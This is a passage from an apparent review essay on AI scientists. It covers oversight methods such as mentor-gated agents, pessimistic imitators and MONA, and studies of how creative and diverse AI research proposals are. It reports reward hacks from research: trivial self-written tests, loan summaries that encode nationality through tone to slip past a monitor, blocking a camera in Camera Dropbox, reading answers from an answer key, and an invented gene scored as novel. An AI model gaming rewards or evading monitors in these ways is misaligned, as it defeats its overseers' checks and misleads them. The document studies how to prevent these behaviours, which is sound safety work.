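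Designers can choose the class of events by limiting how much time and memory a program may use to check whether an event has happened. These limits cannot exclude proposals from the class, because a proposal is an action by the agent, and even the tightest time limit the theorem permits leaves enough time to inspect the agent's latest action.

Cohen and Hutter note that the theorem also holds if the agent's models include doomsday copies only for events in a chosen set. Designers could choose a set that covers execution but not proposals. The agent could then write anything and would still avoid unprecedented experiments. But the designers would have to define execution, and part of the method's appeal is that it works without definitions. Code that runs when someone opens a file would be hard to classify, as would a plan so persuasive that a technician carries it out unasked.

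### Golden handcuffs

The 2020 agent requires far too much computation unless its world-models are very simple. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler successor, though it is still not computable. This agent maximises average reward in the ordinary way, but its designers give it the false belief that it could receive a reward of −L, where L is a large number. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has come to expect good rewards, it sees little to gain from change and a great deal to lose.

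A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If p is the probability the agent assigns to a permanent loss being about to begin, the agent's expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a p of 0.2% is enough for the mentor to take over. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. The chance that such a turn begins falls from one in ten at step 1,000 to one in a hundred at step 1,000,000.

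The new agent can have several mentors, and it learns to match or beat the best of them at almost all times. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove how fast it does so, whereas the earlier results held only in the limit. Their safety result is that the agent never causes an event E before a mentor does if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is E's program length in bits, as in Theorem 1, and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the L that designers need. A single precedent may not free the agent either. If L is a thousand times larger than this minimum, the mentors must be the ones who cause E the first 36 times.

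Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it also gives up some harmless actions. If an outcome takes more skill than the mentors have, the agent may not reach it. This would affect discoveries directly. For example, the event "the agent has just written down a valid cap set larger than the record" takes few words to describe, and a computer can check it. FunSearch's improvement on the cap set problem was such an event, and an agent with a large enough L would have left it to a mentor.

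Their suggested remedy is to use "more powerful or adventurous mentor policies" that someone has formally verified to be safe. This might work, but a mentor that is both adventurous enough to make discoveries and provably safe is close to what the designers set out to build.

Some reliance on a mentor seems unavoidable where mistakes are permanent. To an agent that learns only by trying, "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster" (*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, 2024). However, the agent may not need to ask about everything new. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) allow an agent to apply what it has learned in one state to similar ones. They prove that its questions and its losses compared with the best policy then become rarer over time, even when errors are irreversible.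 Such an AI scientist could perhaps run a slight variation on a known assay without asking, but it would still need the mentor for an experiment unlike any previous one.

### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues use the same caution to fix the KL budget. They propose a pessimistic imitator as the base policy. It starts with several models of the trusted person and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all likelier ones. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns it.

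Suppose that three models of a trusted scientist have weights 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and that α is 0.05. The model with weight 0.03 drops out. The 0.90 model predicts that the scientist would run the new assay 20% of the time and the familiar one 80% of the time, while the 0.07 model predicts the familiar assay every time. The imitator uses the lower prediction for each assay, which is 0% for the new one and 80% for the familiar one. The remaining 20% is the probability that it asks the scientist for help. An ordinary imitator would average the models and run the new assay roughly 18% of the time.

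An agent with any finite KL budget relative to this imitator can never choose the new assay itself. More generally, if the imitator keeps the true model of the scientist among its models, it never gives an action more probability than the scientist does. A budget relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget relative to the scientist, which closes the gap that Theorem 1 exposed. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

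A KL budget constrains the agent most where human experience is missing if the imitator is pessimistic, whereas it constrains the agent least there if the imitator is ordinary. This is because models of the scientist disagree most about situations in which nobody has seen the scientist act, and the pessimistic imitator responds to that disagreement by lowering the probability of actions. In an extreme case, the models agree on nothing, every action gets probability zero, and the agent can only wait or ask for help. Requests for help eventually become rare, since the sum of their cubed probability over all time is finite. But that sum can be large, so a laboratory that keeps changing its methods might face frequent requests for years.

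Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a KL limit which rules out radically inhuman behaviour could also hold back superhuman intelligence, and that their paper "has no roadmap to A+ performance". They aim for an agent that avoids catastrophe and is "decently-superhuman". Nobody has tested even this, because they know of no practical way to build the imitator. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might fail to account for the same possibility.

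### Approval in place of outcomes

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method from Google DeepMind, limits an agent to plans that make sense to an overseer, whether or not those plans have precedents. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacks, which need at least two steps that achieve nothing on their own. For example, an agent might write an easy test and then pass it.

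Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its immediate reward and with all the rewards expected to follow. Writing an easy test therefore pays, because it makes a later reward easier to get. MONA credits an action a in situation s only with

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later on. What actually happens later has no effect on the credit. An easy test now pays only if the overseer thinks that easy tests are a good idea. The basic proposal is older, and *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* traces it mainly to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

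Farquhar and colleagues compared the two training methods in three environments, using the same feedback for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated whether each test was correct, but ignored how much of the problem the tests covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. Under MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

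In the second environment, a loan office, the same model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The data was constructed so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it correctly 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant, it noted a relatively small loan and a stable job. For an English applicant with identical finances, it emphasized how little income was left over. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

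The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives results for a neural network, using data that the Google DeepMind team released. The network hacked in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training but never after MONA, when it did what the designers intended in 99.9% of cases.

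### How much the overseer may know

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer arrives at the forecast. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model make the decision from each summary, and used the quality of that decision as the approval. The hack returned, because the model in training learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy's decisions according to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, from the safest to one that offers no protection.

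| How the overseer forms the approval | What this lets the agent learn |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this action | Only steps in plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Any step whose value the overseer can see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Also hacks that the predictor foresees but does not report |
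| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and looks at the result | Also hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning would teach |

For an AI scientist, the first row would rule out research that the overseer couldn't do. The second row allows more, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, and they used this kind of approval in their main experiments.

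A laboratory would probably want a trained model to do some of the approving. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with two small classifiers, one to recognise intended behaviour and one to recognise hacking. The best run showed no hacking, but it achieved the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. That run had about 1,500 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiments, so the agent may have had too little practice. The experiment is too small to show whether learned approval preserves both safety and skill.

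### The price of being understood

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA won't learn strategies that nobody understands, whether harmful or excellent. They doubt that it could have found Move 37, whose value no human overseer would have foreseen. They describe a trade-off between an agent's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions will do good. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm and people could still detect most reward hacks.

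Requiring that people understand a plan rules out fewer new ideas than requiring that the plan have precedent. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also called *MONA*, point out that an agent may come up with a novel strategy and explain to people why it would work. Using a question to choose which add-on to apply would probably pass, since its point is clear to anyone who has seen facts from different chunks get confused. A KL penalty penalizes an idea according to how rarely the base policy would produce it, whereas approval under MONA depends on whether the overseer sees the point after hearing the explanation. Ideas that work for reasons nobody can yet give would fare badly under both.

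The same arrangement rewards persuasion. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a hack for later, but the agent still gains from making its present step look better than it is, and explanations give it more ways to do so. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that single steps are easier to judge than long plans and recommend steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately. In their programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. MONA does not prevent this hack because it needs only one step, so the researchers relied on a penalty for long programs.

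### Results as evidence and results as reward

MONA keeps the result of an experiment from changing the credit that training gives to the agent's previous step. The agent still sees the result and can use it to choose its next step, so MONA can still be useful for science.

Suppose an AI scientist proposes to test whether a compound slows the growth of certain cells. The overseer forecasts that the test would be quite useful and gives the proposal a reward of 0.7. The experiment finds no effect, and the reward stays at 0.7. The result goes into the record, which the agent and the overseer both read before the next step. If the agent now proposes a larger trial of the same compound without taking the result into account, the overseer gives it a low score. Training therefore rewards a sensible response to the evidence. A reward for positive findings would give the agent a reason to favour experiments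 whose results are easy to manipulate, but this reward does not.

The agent loses the chance to learn from success that it can't explain. If its hunches about which experiments will work are usually right, ordinary reinforcement learning will strengthen them, but MONA will do so only if the overseer comes to see their merit. The overseer can study past results to make better forecasts, which seems harmless as long as the forecasts improve because the overseer understands more. But an overseer who approves whatever resembles past successes, without knowing why they succeeded, has started to reward outcomes again.

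How far the overseer may look ahead also depends on the size of a step. In the comments under the blog post, one of the researchers recommends that the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate consequence of each action. The next screen shows whether a click was a mistake and little else. But in a laboratory, the immediate consequence of "run the assay" is the measurement. If the overseer waits for it before scoring the step, the agent can earn approval by tampering with the measurement within that step. It would be safer to score the decision to run the assay before the result arrives, and to score the analysis separately.

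MONA also governs only how a model learns, so it would not stop a loop that keeps the highest-scoring programs, such as the one in The Agentic Scientist, from preserving altered tests.

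## How creative AI research proposals are

How much discovery these methods would prevent depends on how creative an AI scientist's proposals are. If a system free to propose anything still suggests mostly small variations on published work, caution in execution would prevent few discoveries.

### A formula for creativity

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, score AI proposals with a formula from the psychology of human creativity:

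creativity = originality × utility × non-obviousness = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v).

Here p is the probability that the same generator, given the same prompt again, would produce the same idea. The utility u is how well the idea works when tested, and v is how strongly existing knowledge already suggested that it would work. Each lies between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies its factors, so an idea has no creativity if any factor is zero.

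Suppose an AI scientist has to improve a program that predicts how cells respond to a drug, and it makes one safe proposal and one odd one. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Proposal | p | u | v | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a larger version of the usual network | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Adapt a model of how rumours spread | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

The larger network is the better choice for anyone who only wants accurate predictions, but the rumour model is almost six times as creative. Once a published paper shows that rumour models work on cells, v for the rumour model might rise to 0.9, and its creativity would drop to 0.03, below the larger network's. If the rumour model had failed its test, its creativity would have been zero from the start.

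To estimate p, Xu and colleagues generate a batch of proposals and have a language model group those that express the same idea. An idea's p is its group's share of the batch. In a large batch, most values of 1 − p are close to 1, so the researchers use a logarithmic scale, 1 − log(g)/log(n), where g is the size of the group and n is the size of the batch. In a batch of 112, a unique idea scores 1 on this scale and an idea shared by ten proposals scores 0.51. Using 1 − p, they would score 0.99 and 0.91.

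They calculate u by running the proposal's code and dividing its improvement over a baseline by the largest improvement any proposal achieved on the task. A proposal that does worse than the baseline gets zero. For v, a language model reads the problem and the idea and judges how predictable success was. PhD-level experts checked the reliability of the grouping and these judgements.

Two of these factors, p and u, matter for the plan of proposing freely and acting cautiously. If the generator is the base policy, p is the base probability of an idea, added up over every way of wording it. A KL penalty therefore falls most heavily on the ideas that the formula counts as original. Nobody can calculate u for a proposal that is never carried out, so if a gate blocks unfamiliar experiments, nobody will learn which of the blocked proposals, if any, were creative.

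### Original, novel, diverse, influential

An idea is original in this sense if it differs from the generator's other output, and novel if it differs from what people have already published. An unpublished suggestion that a model makes in every run is therefore novel but unoriginal, while a forgotten method from 1974 that it suggests once in a thousand runs is original despite already being in the literature.

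Diversity is a property of a whole collection of ideas. If group i holds a share pᵢ of the collection, the average originality (without the logarithm) is 1 − Σ pᵢ², the chance that two random draws from the collection express different ideas. A generator whose ideas are mostly original is therefore also diverse, even if every idea has already been published.

Later impact is how much other researchers go on to use an idea. They may ignore an idea even if it is useful and novel. Studies usually measure impact by citations, which take years to accumulate and also depend on how fashionable the topic is.

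### 219,655 ideas from AI agents

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured mainly diversity and distance from earlier work. They grouped papers by shared references into 155 research areas in 12 fields. The areas range from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. They then drew 11,520 sets of five related papers from 2020 to 2025 and gave AI agents the titles and abstracts of each set as a starting point.

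Five agent designs each ran on five language models. The simplest design was a single prompt, and the most elaborate was a version of Co-Scientist, which runs a tournament between competing hypotheses. All except the single prompt could search for further papers, but only those already available when the starting papers came out. The 232,800 runs produced 219,655 usable ideas. Every design included an instruction to produce novel ideas. In one design, Agent Laboratory, the instruction was for an idea "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

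Tang and Yang compared ideas using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. The list defines a direction in a space with many dimensions, and texts about similar things have similar directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 0 for texts with the same direction and 1 for texts whose directions are at right angles.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
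|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between two ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the centre of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the field's most frequent keywords in the following year | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The human papers are the starting papers themselves for breadth, and later papers that cite at least one starting paper for the other measures.

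The AI ideas had 7.5% less breadth than the human papers and were narrower in 11 of the 12 fields. Mathematics was the exception, but even there the ideas stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work did. Combining different systems added little breadth. The average distance between ideas was 0.572 across agent designs and 0.570 across models, both below the human figure.

Agent Laboratory's prompt asked for novelty most insistently. Its ideas moved furthest from the starting papers (0.382) but had the least breadth of any design (0.541), so they seem to have moved in much the same direction each time. Among the five models, GPT-5.4 was the strongest, but its ideas had the least breadth (0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers). This fits a result in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, where stronger, highly aligned models produced better individual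 ideas but added less and less diversity.

Tang and Yang also had a language model split each idea into a research question and its methods. Only 10.5% of the ideas asked a question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% used a method absent from them. New questions were much more common in sociology and business than in the natural sciences and engineering. The agents mostly took a problem from the papers and looked for another way to solve it. The starting papers may be one reason, since Xu and colleagues found that models propose more original ideas when they know less about the task.

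The results on keywords and citations are weaker evidence about creativity. The keyword measure favors popular topics because it uses the keywords that appear most often in the following year's papers, so an idea five years ahead of its field would score badly. GPT-5.4's ideas matched the human papers on citation score, but an AI idea's score is the average for the 20 human papers closest to it. When Tang and Yang tested this method on human papers, its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.155 with the papers' real citation scores.

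Distance from the starting papers isn't a perfectly fair comparison either. A later paper may cite one of the five starting papers for a minor technical point but be about something else, and it would then look adventurous only because its subject is different. Four of the five models were also small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters.

### What embedding distance misses

An embedding mainly captures what a text is about, and a decisive idea may change that very little. A hypothesis and its denial, for example, use nearly the same words. The winning proposal from Lange and colleagues' system was to choose an add-on based on the question. Like all the system's failed proposals, it was about add-ons for long documents, so an embedding model would probably have placed it close to them. Conversely, applying a routine statistical test to bats instead of cancer patients changes most of the nouns,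 which creates distance without adding much of an idea.

The same problem may also appear in Tang and Yang's own figures, where nine in ten ideas brought in a new method yet stayed close to the starting papers. Some of the gap in breadth could come from style, since thousands of different people wrote the human papers, while models that fill in the same template may produce texts that look more alike than their ideas are.

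Distance also doesn't measure quality. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark covering six language models and more than 90,000 proposals, partly addresses this by comparing proposals with the papers that researchers published after a cut-off date. The agents reached only a small fraction of the human level, and they did worse on ideas than on choosing which literature to cite. They were much better at identifying the directions a research community later pursued than the approaches it took. This complements Tang and Yang's result, because agents may propose many new methods without proposing the ones that researchers consider worth trying.

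The evidence in *IdeaTaste*, which includes blinded expert reviews, indicates that proposals matching no later paper were weaker, not merely different or ahead of their time. Expert opinion is an imperfect guide, though, because scientists tend to reward ideas that resemble their own. Evans (2026) found this tendency in a survey of 6,749 scientists, reported in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*.

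### Twelve weeks in 35 laboratories

All of these were proposals on paper. An agent that can run experiments and read other agents' results might come up with better ideas. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research website alphaXiv, let many agents do both.

In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents in 35 laboratories shared a server for papers and a chat workspace for twelve weeks, and they wrote 936 studies with code and data. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so that anyone could check a result by running the code.

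Two Gemini models then compared 202 of the studies with similar human preprints from the same months, without seeing who wrote them. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.08 higher for claims that matched the evidence, but 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication.

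A difference of 0.39 points is small, and the judges may not have been able to measure it. They read only the text, and all 21 text-only judges tested in the same study failed a sanity check that used text with scrambled words.

A second comparison gave a much larger difference. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies on it with 166 papers that leading conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

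| Share of papers that... | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built, but didn't try to fix it. Some of the difference from the human papers must come from selection, because the human papers had all passed peer review at competitive conferences and the agents' studies had not. The agents' community also came to give negative results as much credit as positive ones, which may have made diagnosing problems more attractive than trying to fix them.

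But in controlled trials, when the agents could see one another's scores, they tended to converge on an early leader instead of exploring. A shared scoreboard can therefore narrow a group's ideas even if nobody penalises unfamiliar ones.

The agents were better at finding faults. One laboratory founded a journal, and its agent editor read the code of three submissions and found that the code didn't match the claims in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.

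### Matching what people found

Another way to test creativity is to withhold a human discovery and see whether an AI system can equal it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique that matched the gains of one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains.

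The test measures utility, so an original idea with a small effect would score badly. It also uses only one human paper, which people already knew was a success. Still, the result contrasts with ScientistTwo's success at improving most of the published methods it tackled. Improving an existing method appears to be much easier for these systems than finding a comparable one.

In November 2026, Epoch AI also reported on six models doing the group's own work. The tasks include planning research projects and designing graphics, and Epoch AI judges the output as it would a person's (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In an earlier round in October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the standard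 for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

That last weakness matters for an AI scientist that chooses among its own proposals, because it may rank a good idea below a more conventional one and never test it.

Agents do considerably better when their environment makes them persist. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used Station, an environment in which several agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. They took research questions from three papers selected for oral presentation at a leading machine-learning conference. One question, for example, was whether an agent trained to solve a box-pushing puzzle forms internal plans.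 Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items, withheld them from the agents and cut off internet access. Six agents, running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, then investigated each question.

The agents had no score to improve, so they had to judge for themselves which results were interesting. Du and Chung expected that the agents' judgement might differ from that of human researchers, and that the agents might drift towards easy questions and then exaggerate their importance. So they added a supervisor agent, which kept each agent on its chosen direction for a minimum period and allowed a change only in exceptional cases. Every agent also had to stop at regular intervals and consider how a human researcher would see its work.

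Station recovered 62.7% of the withheld findings on average. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 recovered 15.4%, and The AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model it used. Station's scores ranged from 41.9%, on a question that required the agents to train their own networks before studying them, to 75.8% on the puzzle question.

The models may have seen one of these papers in training, since it dates from 2025. But memory can't be the main explanation, because the other systems ran on some of the same models and recovered far less. When Du and Chung removed both the supervisor and the periodic reflection, recovery on the puzzle question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. Most of Station's lead on that question therefore came from something other than these two features, perhaps from letting several agents pursue their own directions in parallel.

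The supervisor is relevant to caution because agents discovered more when it restricted what they could do next. It limited their changes of direction but let them choose the direction.

Rediscovery shows that a system can reach a finding people valued, but the finding is no longer novel. Du and Chung also gave Station two questions without known answers. One was about subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. Some of the agents' results closely matched findings published after the models' training data ended. The agents also proposed a new explanation of why traits sometimes fail to transfer in subliminal learning, and a way to restore the transfer.

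When the agents missed something, it was usually the deeper part of an explanation. In the puzzle task, they found signs of internal plans but did not discover that the plans run both forwards and backwards. Du and Chung also report that the agents put considerable effort into directions that human researchers find unpromising.

### Do more diverse ideas give better results?

A narrow range of ideas would matter less if the ideas were the right ones. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more varied ideas improve results on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the data-science website Kaggle. An agent wins a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants.

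They looked at the first ideas an agent drafted for each task, at most five, and noted which kind of machine-learning model each idea would use. They measured diversity as the entropy of these choices,

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of ideas that use model type i. An agent that always plans the same type has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its plans equally among eight types has 3 bits. Across 11,000 runs with six language models, agents with higher entropy won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. This alone proves little, because the stronger language models were also the ones with more diverse ideas, and their strength could explain the medals.

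Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on 22 of the tasks with a single language model, DeepSeek R1. The normal agents had instructions to vary their ideas and to move from simple plans to complex ones. For the comparison, the researchers replaced these instructions with a request for similar ideas. The share of tasks on which an agent tried at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

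About half of this drop came from two competitions, both on converting written text into its spoken form. The less diverse agents kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes made the same mistake, but they had other plans to fall back on. So diversity helped partly by giving the agent a plan it could carry out. Current models program far better than DeepSeek R1, so this benefit has probably shrunk. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect diversity to matter more in future for exploring possible solutions.

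Proposing varied plans can raise the chance that at least one works. Suppose each of five plans has a 40% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 92% if the plans are independent, but only 40% if they are so alike that they succeed or fail together. The agent benefits from this variety only if it can test which plan worked.

### Why checkable problems are different

These results are mostly modest compared with AI systems' solutions to major mathematical problems, probably because mathematical solutions are easier to check. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that in mathematics and program search, a computer can verify a candidate solution with negligible effort, often as soon as the system has generated it. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

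When proposals can be checked quickly and reliably, a system can succeed even if most of its proposals are bad. If each proposal independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving the problem, 30,000 proposals have a 95% chance of including at least one solution. A computer may check them all in an afternoon, while a laboratory running one experiment a day would take 82 years. Most of the studies above measured typical proposals or whole collections of them, but a mathematical discovery depends only on the best one.

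If the check had a flaw, a search through many mediocre proposals would find the rare ones that exploit it as efficiently as it finds the rare good ones. Generating many mediocre proposals is therefore useful only where the check is close to complete, as it was for FunSearch's cap sets.

The successes in mathematics differ from Tang and Yang's study in other ways besides easy checking. Mathematicians had already stated these famous problems, so the systems didn't have to choose a question, and Tang and Yang's agents rarely came up with new questions. The successes also came from much stronger models than most of those in the study, and people hear less about the failures. Easy checking also can't explain why mathematics was the exception on breadth in the study, since nobody checked any of the ideas there.

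If an AI scientist in a field with costly tests were allowed to propose anything, someone would still have to pick the few proposals worth testing out of thousands. The agents in Station and in Epoch AI's tasks were poor judges of what was worth pursuing.

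## Whether caution in training makes proposals narrow

Current AI scientists make narrow proposals. Cautious training might be the cause, but developers shape a language model in several ways, and at least four of them could narrow its proposals.

| Possible cause | How it would narrow proposals | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the base model | A penalty makes ideas costly if the base model rarely produces them | Weakening the penalty makes proposals more varied |
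| Reward maximisation | Training favours the highest-scoring idea over all others | Weakening the penalty makes proposals less varied |
| Raters' taste | People prefer typical answers, and the reward reflects this | Variety falls during training on human preferences, even among equally good answers |
| Refusal and hedging | A model that has learned to decline risky requests also avoids bold ideas | Proposals are narrowest near dangerous subjects, and removing the safety training widens them |

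Designers add penalties and refusals for safety. Raters are also averse to the unfamiliar, but nobody chose that aversion for safety. Maximising reward doesn't involve an aversion to the unfamiliar.

### Five hypotheses

Suppose a researcher asks an AI scientist why a tumour has stopped responding to a drug, and the base model has five hypotheses, A to E. A is the textbook explanation and E is an odd one. The numbers are invented, except those in the last column, which are calculated from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

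| Hypothesis | Base probability | Reward | Best policy, no penalty | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.70 | 0% | 35% |
| B | 30% | 0.75 | 100% | 43% |
| C | 20% | 0.70 | 0% | 17% |
| D | 9% | 0.65 | 0% | 5% |
| E | 1% | 0.60 | 0% | 0.3% |

Without a penalty, the best policy always proposes B, even if B is only slightly better than A, because every other proposal lowers the average reward and variety doesn't count towards it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) described this collapse in language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts.

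With a penalty of 0.1, all five hypotheses survive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that the best policy under a KL penalty gives some probability to every output the base model can produce. But that probability may be negligible. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two outputs that are equally likely under the base model and differ in reward by 0.1. With the penalty weight β at 0.001, a common setting, the better output becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

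Suppose E is the best hypothesis and earns 0.95. Without a penalty, the best policy always proposes E. With β at 0.1, it proposes E about 10% of the time. A strong penalty, with β at 1, keeps the proposals varied but almost entirely blocks the best hypothesis, which the policy then proposes only 1.3% of the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula to find the penalty at which two outputs become equally likely. E earns 0.20 more than B but starts out 30 times less likely, so that penalty is 0.20/ln(30), or about 0.06. With a smaller penalty, the policy produces E more often than B, and with a larger one, less often.

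Removing the penalty does not guarantee that training will find E, because the model has to propose E before it can earn the reward. If it makes eight attempts in each round, E appears in only about 8% of rounds at first. Meanwhile, training makes B more likely and E even rarer.

### Why lost alternatives cost so little

The usual penalty uses the reverse KL divergence, which weights each output by p(x), the probability that the trained model produces it. The penalty is therefore large if the trained model often produces an output that was unlikely under the original model, but a hypothesis that the trained model has stopped proposing has a weight of zero and adds nothing to the sum.

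In the example, the penalty is 0.9 nats for always proposing A and 4.6 nats for always proposing E, although both policies drop four of the five hypotheses. Dropping hypotheses affects the penalty only indirectly, because the probability of the remaining hypothesis has to rise to 100%.

The forward KL, Σ π(x) · ln(π(x)/p(x)), weights each output by its probability under the base model instead. It becomes infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to any output the base model could produce.

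In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both the reverse and the forward KL while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. They took the model at its best, just before its results on new problems began to fall, and continued training with a penalty, weighted by β, on the reverse KL from that point. Raising β reduced the reverse KL sharply but the forward KL much less, a sign that the model was still losing solution patterns it had once used. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed the decline in results, while a value of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving.

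Penalising the forward KL does not fully solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that this penalty, like the reverse KL penalty, preserves the probability ratio between equally rewarded outputs. If A and E both pass under a pass-or-fail reward, A therefore stays 40 times as likely as E. Either penalty can favour a single peak or cover them all, depending on the rewards, the base probabilities and the strength of the penalty, so they also dispute the common rule that reverse KL does the first and forward KL the second.

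### One target for every cancer

Owkin's company report, *Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery*, describes training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to propose targets for cancer drugs. A panel of language models scored each proposal for novelty, scientific rationale, suitability as a drug target, clinical feasibility and likely revenue. Early in training, without a KL penalty, the model began to propose the same target, CXCR4, for every cancer. Owkin restored the penalty and reports that this preserved the original diversity of the model's proposals.

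The novelty score did not prevent the collapse because the judge compared each proposal with the literature, not with the model's other proposals. Owkin therefore rewarded novelty but not originality, as defined earlier, and nothing in the reward discouraged repetition.

The case fits the prediction that reward maximisation narrows proposals and a penalty widens them. But it is weak evidence, because Owkin gives no figures comparing the variety of proposals with and without the penalty and cites no paper on this training run.

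Owkin also describes a reward hack in which the model proposed a drug against TREG3R, a gene that does not exist, and scored highly for novelty. The company now checks every target against tables of known genes and gives invented ones a reward of zero. This check distinguishes real but unfamiliar targets from invented ones, which a KL penalty cannot do.

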